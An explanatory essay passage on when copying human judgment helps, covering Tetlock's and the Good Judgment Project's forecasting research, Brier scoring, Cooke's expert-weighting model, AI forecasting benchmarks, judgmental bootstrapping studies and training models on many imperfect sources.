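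Klein and Kahneman also disagreed about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks such as preparing for take-off, but thinks that in a confusing situation the hard part is recognising which item applies. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in confusing situations, because a list of questions about where the information came from can restrain overconfidence. He also thinks people should postpone their intuitions until they have gathered the facts. Klein fears that this kind of discipline prevents mistakes but also suppresses insights.

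A builder collecting judgments to copy can test the last point instead of taking a side on it. She can ask the expert for a first impression, ask again after a full review, and score both against what happened.

### An emergency physician and an auditor

Kahneman later wrote that diagnosticians work in a sufficiently regular environment and stock pickers don't (quoted in Caulfield 2011, *Two Educational Contexts*). But Hogarth's own example of a wicked environment is a physician in an emergency room (quoted in the blog post *Is teaching a wicked game*), and both descriptions can apply to the same physician during a single shift.

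When a doctor judges that a patient with chest pain is about to get much worse, she usually finds out within hours whether she was right. She has seen many such patients, and there are real warning signs. This judgment is a good candidate for copying, provided the builder records what she sees and hears as well as what she types. She gets poor feedback when she decides that a patient can safely go home. If he has a heart attack two days later, he may go to another hospital, and she will remember him as a success. A builder should trace what happened to the patients she discharged and train on those outcomes.

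Her sense that a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern falls somewhere in between. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing anomalies as a sign of real expertise, but Meehl's broken-leg argument also applies, so someone should count how often this sense is right. A copy could reasonably treat the feeling as a reason to order another test, but not as a diagnosis.

An auditor who judges whether a company's customers will pay their bills learns within months whether she was right. Her judgment is probably worth copying, although a formula based on thousands of past invoices may do just as well. Shanteau told Kahneman and Klein that auditors may be much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Fraud is rare and people hide it, so an auditor who approves a dishonest company's accounts usually gets no sign that she was wrong. Twenty years of this may teach her very little about detecting fraud, and copying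 her verdicts would mean copying whatever habits she formed.

Parts of an experienced auditor's work on fraud may still be worth emulating. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, divides an audit judgment into components, such as choosing which cues to examine, and argues that an experienced auditor's knowledge may help more with some components than with others. If the auditor is good at choosing cues, someone building a system could copy those choices and fit the cues' weights to known cases of fraud. Those cases include only frauds that were caught, so the system might still miss the kinds that auditors have always missed.

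## Forecasting tournaments and other scored tests of people

Reputation, experience and confidence are poor guides to who reasons well, so a builder might do better to test people and score their answers. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with forecasts of world events. Forecasters can't look up the answers while a question is open, and anyone can check their forecasts a few months later.

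### Scoring a probability

Forecasters in these tests usually state probabilities, and researchers usually mark them with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives rain a 90% chance scores

**if it rains: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01**

**if it stays dry: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81**

Low scores are good. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The forecaster who says 30% every morning, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, gets 0.21, so perfect calibration alone earns her very little. Forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. (Some researchers add the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.)

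### Tetlock's political experts

From the 1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Cato Unbound reports some 28,000 predictions, while a 2007 review in the *International Journal of Forecasting* reports 82,361. Both counts probably describe the same data, since Tetlock typically asked for the chances of three outcomes (such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same), and three times 28,000 is close to 82,361.

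The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from Tetlock's book that experts are bad but other people are worse, though people often retell the result as proof that experts are useless.

Tetlock also found that experts he called foxes, who draw on many small ideas and adjust them case by case, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who explain as much as possible with one big theory. He borrowed the labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%, and hedgehogs did considerably worse than random guessing.

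Tetlock then asked the experts about regions and subjects far from their own. Foxes forecast more accurately in their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast less accurately in theirs. Perhaps someone with a favourite theory and a lot of knowledge can always find facts to support it. Whatever the reason, a builder who chose to copy hedgehogs for their specialist knowledge would have made the copy less accurate.

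### How the superforecasters were found

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required at least a bachelor's degree. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012, and could change their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed.

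After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental groups. They called these 60 people, about the top 2%, superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12.

The superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. In the first week of a question, they scored 0.25 on the doubled scale, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, when the answer was often fairly clear, the scores were 0.07 and 0.26. So the superforecasters were about as accurate at the start of a question as the untrained people were at the end.

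Superforecasters also kept their lead over time. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated .65 with accuracy in the next.

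### How much of a winner's lead is luck

The lasting lead is surprising because top scorers normally fall back. Every score is partly skill and partly luck, and whoever finishes first has usually had some of both. Next year the skill remains but the luck doesn't, so the winner's score tends to move towards the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. How far she falls depends on the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between people that comes from lasting differences in skill:

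**expected true lead = reliability × observed lead**

If forecasters average 0.20, where lower is better, and the winner scores 0.08, her observed lead is 0.12. With a reliability of 0.5, her true lead is probably about 0.06, so the best guess for her score next year is 0.14. She is still a good person to copy, but anyone building a system to copy her should expect it to score about 0.14 rather than 0.08.

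If people's skill doesn't change, the correlation between one year's scores and the next year's estimates how reliable the scores are. With a correlation of .65, regression to the mean would shrink the same lead from 0.12 to about 0.08. Yet Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters regressed.

One likely reason is that they spent the second year on teams with other excellent forecasters, and any improvement from this could have hidden the expected decline. The researchers didn't have a comparison group of similar top scorers working alone, so nobody knows how well the superforecasters would have done without each other.

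Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) provide cleaner evidence of individual skill in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. They left out the elite teams and analysed 743 other people who forecast in both years. They compared each forecast with others on the same question, so that people couldn't gain an advantage by choosing easy questions. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each attempted about 15 of them. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. This kind of forecasting therefore involves real skill, and even a short test can detect some of it.

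A longer test measures skill more reliably. If 50 questions give a reliability of 0.5, a standard formula implies that 100 similar questions would give about 0.67, and 200 would give 0.80. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. They acknowledge that this doesn't suit every setting. A hospital with 30 senior doctors has too few people to select the top 2%.

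### Training, teams and traits

The researchers had assigned people to training and teams at random, so they could measure the effect of each. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for mistakes like overconfidence. People who took it were more accurate for the rest of the forecasting year. Working in teams, whose members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning online, improved accuracy more than the training did.

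| Feature | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Intelligence tests combined | .22 |
| Political knowledge | .22 |
| Training in probability | .17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .10 |
| Calling oneself a fox or a hedgehog | No significant relation |

Most of the volunteers were clever, scoring about as well as Massachusetts Institute of Technology students on the Cognitive Reflection Test. This probably makes intelligence look less important than it is. The link between intelligence and accuracy also weakened with practice. Scores on one puzzle test correlated .22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and .10 on the last 50. People who spent longer on a question and updated their forecasts more often were also more accurate, though frequent updaters have the added benefit of later news.

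The last row of the table suggests that asking people how they think is a poor way to find foxes. Mellers and colleagues used a single question, which may have been too crude, whereas Tetlock had sorted his experts with a longer questionnaire. People are also poor at noticing their own biases, so it isn't surprising that their descriptions of their own thinking were not much use.

Some of this accuracy comes from the setting rather than the person. Copying one superforecaster would leave out the 11 teammates who argued with her. Anyone trying to emulate good forecasters would probably do well to train people and put them in teams before collecting their forecasts, because the random assignment shows that both steps improve accuracy, while traits like open-mindedness only correlate with it.

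### What superforecasters do better

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) asked whether good forecasters have less bias, less noise or more information. In their model, all the signs that bear on an event add up to a hidden total, and the event happens if that total is above zero. Each forecaster estimates the total from the signs she has noticed.

- **Bias** is the average reading minus the average total.
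- **Information** is the covariance between the readings and the total, which measures how closely they move together. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **Noise** is the variance of the readings minus that covariance, or whatever movement in them has nothing to do with the total.

A game with two coin tosses shows how information, noise and bias differ. A player has to forecast whether both tosses will come up heads. If someone tells her the real first toss, she says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and her answers vary because she has information. If someone tells her a toss from a different game and she doesn't realise, she gives the same two answers equally often, but the variation is noise. If she wrongly believes that the coin favours heads, her answers are biased upwards.

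Satopää and colleagues compared superforecasters with untrained individuals on 140 yes-or-no questions, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.08 on the ordinary scale, compared with 0.19 for the untrained individuals.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Cut in the untrained group's expected Brier score |
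|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |

Noise, bias and information interact, so the benefit of removing bias depends on how much noise is left. To measure each one's contribution, the researchers changed them one at a time in all six possible orders and averaged the results. By this estimate, lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for a third and more information for a sixth. The figure for bias is the least certain, and the probability that the superforecasters were less biased at all is 90%.

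Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, though its designers had meant it to correct biases. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied the model to crowds and found that averaging people's forecasts works the same way.

A copy of a forecaster's average policy would have none of her random scatter, but it could keep other errors that the model includes in "noise". Copying an ordinary forecaster therefore may not give a builder the half of the superforecasters' advantage that the model attributes to lower noise. Suppose a forecaster raises her estimate of war whenever a president gives an angry speech, though such speeches predict nothing. In the model, this is noise because it is unrelated to what happens, but she does it every time, and so would her copy. Overconfidence is also part of noise in the model. The builder could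 estimate how much noise a copy would remove by giving the same person the same evidence twice, some weeks apart, and measuring how much her answers differ.

In the last ten days or so before a question closed, the superforecasters became slightly more biased than ordinary trained teams because they pushed their probabilities for unlikely events too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to win the tournament. If an event has a 5% chance, moving the forecast from 5% to 0% improves the Brier score by 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.0975 if it does. This makes the score worse on average but improves it 19 times out of 20, which is tempting for someone near the top of a leaderboard. A system that copied these late forecasts would also pick up the contest tactics.

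### Weighting a small panel of experts

A government that wants to know how likely a volcano is to erupt next month can't run a two-year tournament, and it may have only eight volcanologists to ask. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a method for panels of this size, and published it in a 1991 book. Scientists have since used it to assess eruptions on Montserrat, accidents at nuclear plants and rising sea levels.

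Each expert answers ten or more questions from her field whose answers she doesn't know but the researchers do, or soon will. She gives three figures for each: a low one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below her low figure, 45% between her low and middle figures, 45% between her middle and high figures, and 5% above her high figure. For 20 questions, those shares are 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers.

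An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least as far from the expected pattern as she did. The score falls very quickly as her answers stray further from that pattern.

| True answers in the four bands | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | About 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | About 0.0001 |

The expert in the last row was 90% sure that each range contained the true value, but half of them did not. This kind of result is common. Of the 320 experts in 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015, about seven in ten had a calibration score below 0.05.

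A calibrated expert may still give ranges too wide to be useful, so each expert also gets a score for informativeness, which rises as her ranges get narrower. The two scores decide how much she counts:

**weight = calibration × informativeness**

Experts whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff get a weight of zero. Informativeness usually differs between experts by a factor of two or three, while calibration can differ by a factor of thousands, so calibration largely determines the weights. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

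Weights will do well on the questions used to set them, so in 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed the 33 studies by setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and scoring the panel on the rest. On the questions that set the weights, the weighted panel had beaten a plain average of the experts in 32 studies. On the held-out questions it won in 26, by a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. Its calibration there was about a quarter worse than the plain average's, but it was roughly twice as informative. Which method is better depends on the decision. An engineer choosing the height of a dam might prefer the plain average's wider, better-calibrated ranges.

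In 2008 Robert Clemen, who studies decisions, tested the weights by holding out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for them. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to the weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in the panel's answer to that same question. Both agreed that the method needed testing on new questions. The later results favour Cooke, though he did much of the testing himself.

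In 2021, Cooke and two colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck, by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real experts differed far more than the shuffled ones. So a short test can identify better-calibrated experts, at least for questions like those in the test. If the test asks about past eruptions and the government wants to know about a volcano that behaves in a new way, the scores may be a poor guide.

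### Whether the skill carries over to new subjects

In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region, by length and by whether they had two possible answers or more, and found that people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. But the questions were all about politics and economics, and they stayed open for about three and a half months on average.

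In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a harder test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Four of the AI questions had answers by the summer of 2025. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For a gold medal by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

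Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, the superforecasters by more. Across all the questions with known answers, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The short-term scores also didn't help settle the tournament's main disagreement, about the risk of human extinction by 2100, because estimates of that risk did not differ noticeably between people who scored well and people who scored badly.

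In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked 18 months of newer forecasts against events and found much the same pattern. He had made several of the forecasts himself, and many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI.

| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
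| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

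Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says you would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the company heads predicted for the next six months to happen within six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

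The five misses in the table are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones. AI began improving faster in 2024, so people who expected a return to the older, slower trend were wrong about test scores, task lengths and revenue together. The mistake is still serious for anyone who hoped that averaging forecasts would help, because nearly everyone erred in the same direction. The table also doesn't show that company leaders are better forecasters in general. They know things that outsiders don't, but they also profit when people expect fast progress, and they would probably have made similar predictions if progress had been slow.

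Superforecasters' habits may explain part of their error. In the tournament data that Satopää and colleagues analysed, the status quo changed in only about one question in five, and untrained forecasters expected too much change. Someone who learned to expect little change would have scored well. In a field that changes every few months, the same habit leads to forecasts of too little change. This explanation fits the data, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. If it is right, a copy of a superforecaster needs to be tested again in each new subject, however good the superforecaster's record is.

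### AI forecasters against professionals

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems in the same way as people. In October 2025 the best language model trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

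The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard the newer questions are. The benchmark also includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, reports that forecasters could see the market price, that 442 of 527 scored worse than it, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying the price would therefore have outscored most of the field, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence that a system can reason.

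AI systems have also done well in live contests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, took back his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. When he wrote in August, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a public contest on a large forecasting site, and bots held five of the top ten places.

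In the most recent direct comparison (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus competed against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a margin to distinguish from chance. Their lead had been 1.25 points in the spring and about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and people still took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

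Wilson also tried teams of different sizes. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. Averaging can't make up for adding many weak forecasters that may well be wrong in the same direction. With bots, as with Cooke's experts, it helped to identify the good forecasters before averaging.

Existing systems do about as well as top forecasters on ordinary questions about the next few months, so a builder has little accuracy left to gain by copying those forecasters' answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the open question is how far this success extends to less standard questions, such as how one party winning an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Answers to these are hard to score, whether they come from people or machines, because only one party wins and nobody finds out what the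 market would have done if the other had.

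## Experiments that copied people and tested the copy

Researchers can test whether a copy of someone's judgment is as accurate as the person. They fit a system to the person's judgments, give both the same cases, and score both against the truth. Psychologists began doing this with simple formulas in the 1960s, and computer scientists now do it with neural networks. The copy is often more accurate than the person, though usually by a small margin.

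### Copying 29 psychologists

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist saw the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The test gave 11 scores per patient, and clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores was what mattered. If they were right, a formula that merely added up the scores should have done badly.

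For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings. Researchers call the result a model of the judge. Goldberg used the diagnoses only afterwards, to score the psychologists and their models.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Copy of a typical psychologist | .31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
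| Best psychologist | .39 |
| Best of the 29 copies | .43 |
| Simple formula based on actual diagnoses | .44 |

Twenty-five of the 29 copies beat the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the copies to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

A builder would need the diagnoses to identify the best psychologist in the table and copy that person. The best psychologist also changed from one group of patients to the next, and didn't always produce the best copy. Goldberg looked for a way to identify good judges without using the diagnoses. He found that how closely a formula could reproduce someone's ratings was unrelated to accuracy. Copies of psychologists who agreed with the group did about as well as the group, while copies of dissenters did either much better or much worse, so a builder who copies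 a dissenter without outcome data can't know which to expect.

### Why a copy can beat the original

The explanation comes from the full version of the lens model, whose main term Kuncel and colleagues used to explain why experts lose to formulas. Put the ratings and the diagnoses on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split each of them into a part that a weighted sum of the test scores can reproduce and a remainder:

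**rating = Rs × (reproducible part) + √(1 − Rs²) × (remainder)**

**diagnosis = Re × (predictable part) + √(1 − Re²) × (remainder)**

Rs is the psychologist's consistency, and Re is the predictability of the diagnoses. To get the psychologist's accuracy, multiply the two lines together and average over all patients. The remainder from a fitted formula is unrelated to every test score, so two of the four products average to zero. What is left is

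**judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)**

Here G, the quality of the weights, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. C is the correlation between the two remainders, and it measures any insight that a weighted sum can't express. The copy has no remainder, so its accuracy is simply

**copy's accuracy = G × Re**

For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Re was .46, Rs was .77 and C was .08. The copy's accuracy is .68 × .46, or about .31. For the psychologist, the first term is 77% of that, or .24, and the second term adds about .05. The total of .29 differs slightly from the measured .28 because the inputs are rounded averages. Departing from their own usual weights therefore lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about .07 and raised it by about .05, which left the copy slightly more accurate.

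Rs is supposed to measure consistency, but it also falls when a judge consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Suppose a psychologist always applies the same rule, treating a high score on one scale as alarming only when another score is low. Her Rs would be below 1 even though she is perfectly consistent, and the copy would lose her rule. A more flexible copy, such as a neural network, could learn the rule, but that would help only if the rule is good.

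A copy of the 29 psychologists' average judgment was less accurate than the average itself (.33 versus .35). Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so copying could remove little more, and it still lost the useful judgment that the copy missed.

### How much of the judge is in the copy

A copy might outperform the judge because it keeps the judge's wisdom without the lapses. Dawes tested this explanation by comparing the judges' weights with random ones. For each of five studies, he and Bernard Corrigan made 10,000 formulas with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue in advance, so that higher test scores, for example, counted in an applicant's favour.

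| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values of shapes in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

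The copies beat the judges in every study, but random weights did about as well as the copies overall, and equal weights did better than both. The judges' opinions about how much each cue should count therefore added little or nothing. The copies mainly preserved the judges' knowledge of whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction. A builder could get that in an afternoon by asking the expert to list the cues and mark each with a plus or minus sign, instead of collecting thousands of judgments.

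Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and their copies were right about 72%. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios had a few extreme values, which can badly distort a weighted sum. After he rescaled those ratios, 72% of the copies beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

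### What later comparisons found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. The judges' accuracy averaged .55 and their copies' averaged .64. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people could learn from feedback, because judges outside the laboratory seldom get any. The copies were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of .07.

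It is less clear whether copying helps experts, because two reasonable analyses give opposite answers. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. When they corrected for problems such as measurement error, using a somewhat smaller set of tasks, the overall gain rose to .23 and experts gained slightly more than novices. Both reviews calculated the copies' accuracy from the lens model equation, which slightly overstates it, since a formula usually does worse on cases that weren't used to fit it.

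Karelaia and Hogarth found that copying helped less when judges had to find the cues themselves. In those tasks C averaged .13, compared with .03 when the experimenter supplied the cues, probably because the judges noticed things that nobody had written down. A copy built from the written record lacks this information, and the same problem arose in copying the better bail judges. It is worth checking whether an expert does better in person than from the file before replacing her with a copy.

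### Why shared errors survive

Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information means, a system that copies their strategy will copy the misconception too. Algebra shows how much such shared errors limit what averaging can achieve.

Suppose n people judge the same cases. Each person's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. Squaring the sum of the errors gives n squares, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives

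**variance of the average error = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρσ²**

The first term shrinks as more people join, but the second approaches ρσ² and stays there.

For example, surveyors' errors in valuing houses might have a standard deviation of £20,000, and might correlate at .25 because the surveyors all use the same outdated price index. Each surveyor could still be unbiased on average, since the index may be too high for some streets and too low for others.

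| Number of surveyors | Typical error of their average if errors are unrelated | If errors have a correlation of .25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| 4 | £10,000 | £13,200 |
| 25 | £4,000 | £10,600 |
| 1,000 | £600 | £10,000 |

The average valuation from a thousand of these surveyors is no more accurate than the average from four whose mistakes are unrelated. A system trained on all thousand would learn their average valuation, including its £10,000 error.

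Goldberg's psychologists seem to have been in much the same position. Averaging their ratings raised accuracy from .28 to .35, and a similar formula in a footnote by Dawes implies that any two psychologists' ratings correlated at roughly .6. Averaging an unlimited number of similar psychologists would then still reach only about .35, well below the .44 from a formula based on diagnoses. The psychologists agreed partly because they were right and partly because they made the same mistakes, and averaging can't separate the two.

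### Chess networks that beat their teachers

A neural network trained on many people's behaviour can average across them without explicit instruction. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each network received a game's moves as text and learned to predict what came next, without being given the board or the rules. Three networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. On this scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the available game points.

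The network gives each possible move a probability. It can pick moves in proportion to those probabilities, which imitates the whole mix of players, or always pick the most likely move. Researchers control this with a setting called temperature. Near zero, the network almost always picks the most likely move. At that setting, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

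Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary under their assumptions. Suppose the network has learned the players' mixture perfectly and each player contributes equally to every position. If it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. Always picking the most likely move amounts to taking a vote among the players, which can produce a better result than any of them would get alone.

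If 40% of players find the only good move in a position and the rest split evenly among six blunders, each blunder gets 10%. A network that plays each move as often as the players do will play the good move 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move will play it every time. But if the other 60% of players all make the same tempting but bad capture, the network that plays the most common move will always make that capture and do worse than the average player.

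The vote therefore works only if the players make different mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than players rated up to 1000. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third network failed to play better than the players it was trained on. A weak player may play like a better player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not simply be a 2000-rated player who makes them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one. All three networks were small and played without the board position as input, so 1500 may have been close to the best any of them could do.

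The gains came mostly from a few positions. Taking the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with weaker players playing reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. Zhang and colleagues stress that their networks removed errors, and that the results are no evidence that the networks found ideas beyond the reach of a human expert.

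### Listening to whoever knows

A group can also know more than any of its members because different people know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a copy of many people can beat all of them. They tested each by training language models on short texts that simulated experts wrote about invented people and places, so the models couldn't already know the answers.

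- **Denoising** is the voting that seems to have happened in chess. Each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.
- **Selection** means relying on whoever knows the subject. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote more often about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.
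- **Generalization** means combining facts that no single expert had put together. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, the model might work out where the book's author was born. It managed this on 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60%.

Selection is the most hopeful of these for anyone worried about shared errors. Suppose 95 people share a misconception about a tax rule and five tax lawyers know better. If everyone writes about the rule once, the misconception outnumbers the correct version 95 to 5. If each lawyer instead writes about it 40 times while the others still write once, the correct version outnumbers the misconception 200 to 95. Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy of two sources can beat both only if the source that is better on a question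 also tends to supply more of the text about it.

Real writing may not meet this condition. Lawyers write more about tax than other people do, but people with strong and mistaken views about vaccines or the stock market also write a great deal. The experiment shows that selection works when experts mostly write about what they know. It doesn't show that selection can overcome a popular misconception, because the simulated experts' false beliefs still seem to have been drawn at random.

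### When the most common answer is wrong

Language models now often answer a question many times and choose the most common answer. One method, test-time reinforcement learning, treats that answer as correct and trains the model to give it more often. This lets the model practise on questions that have no answer key.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide this method's errors into two kinds. In the first, the model usually gives the right answer, but a wrong one happens to win a small vote. This rapidly becomes less likely as more votes are taken. In the second, the model usually gives the wrong answer, so more votes make a wrong result more likely, as they would for the Linda problem. Wang and colleagues reduced the harm from the first kind by training more cautiously on questions where the votes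 were split. They did not try to fix the second kind, because a confident wrong majority can't be distinguished from a confident right one without outside information.

Robots that learn from people have a similar problem. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, note that a robot can ignore occasional slips by copying whatever its teachers do most often, but this fails if most of the examples come from people who aren't experts. They had the robot also consider actions close to the demonstrated ones, and look for a simple policy that would explain the demonstrations as imperfect attempts at the same thing. With demonstrations from 20 people, in tasks that included air hockey, this worked better than copying what people did. The method assumes that the teachers are all trying to show the same task and that their errors are fairly small. If nearly all of them made the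 same large error, such as aiming well to the left of the puck, the robot would presumably learn it as part of the task.

Checking answers can succeed where voting fails. Suppose a check accepts most right answers and few wrong ones. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the effect from Bayes' theorem:

**odds after the check = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)**

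A system that is right 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4 of being right. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over many of its independent answers would almost always be wrong. But a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 10. An accepted answer has odds of 10 to 4, or a 71% chance of being right. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality raises this to 96%.

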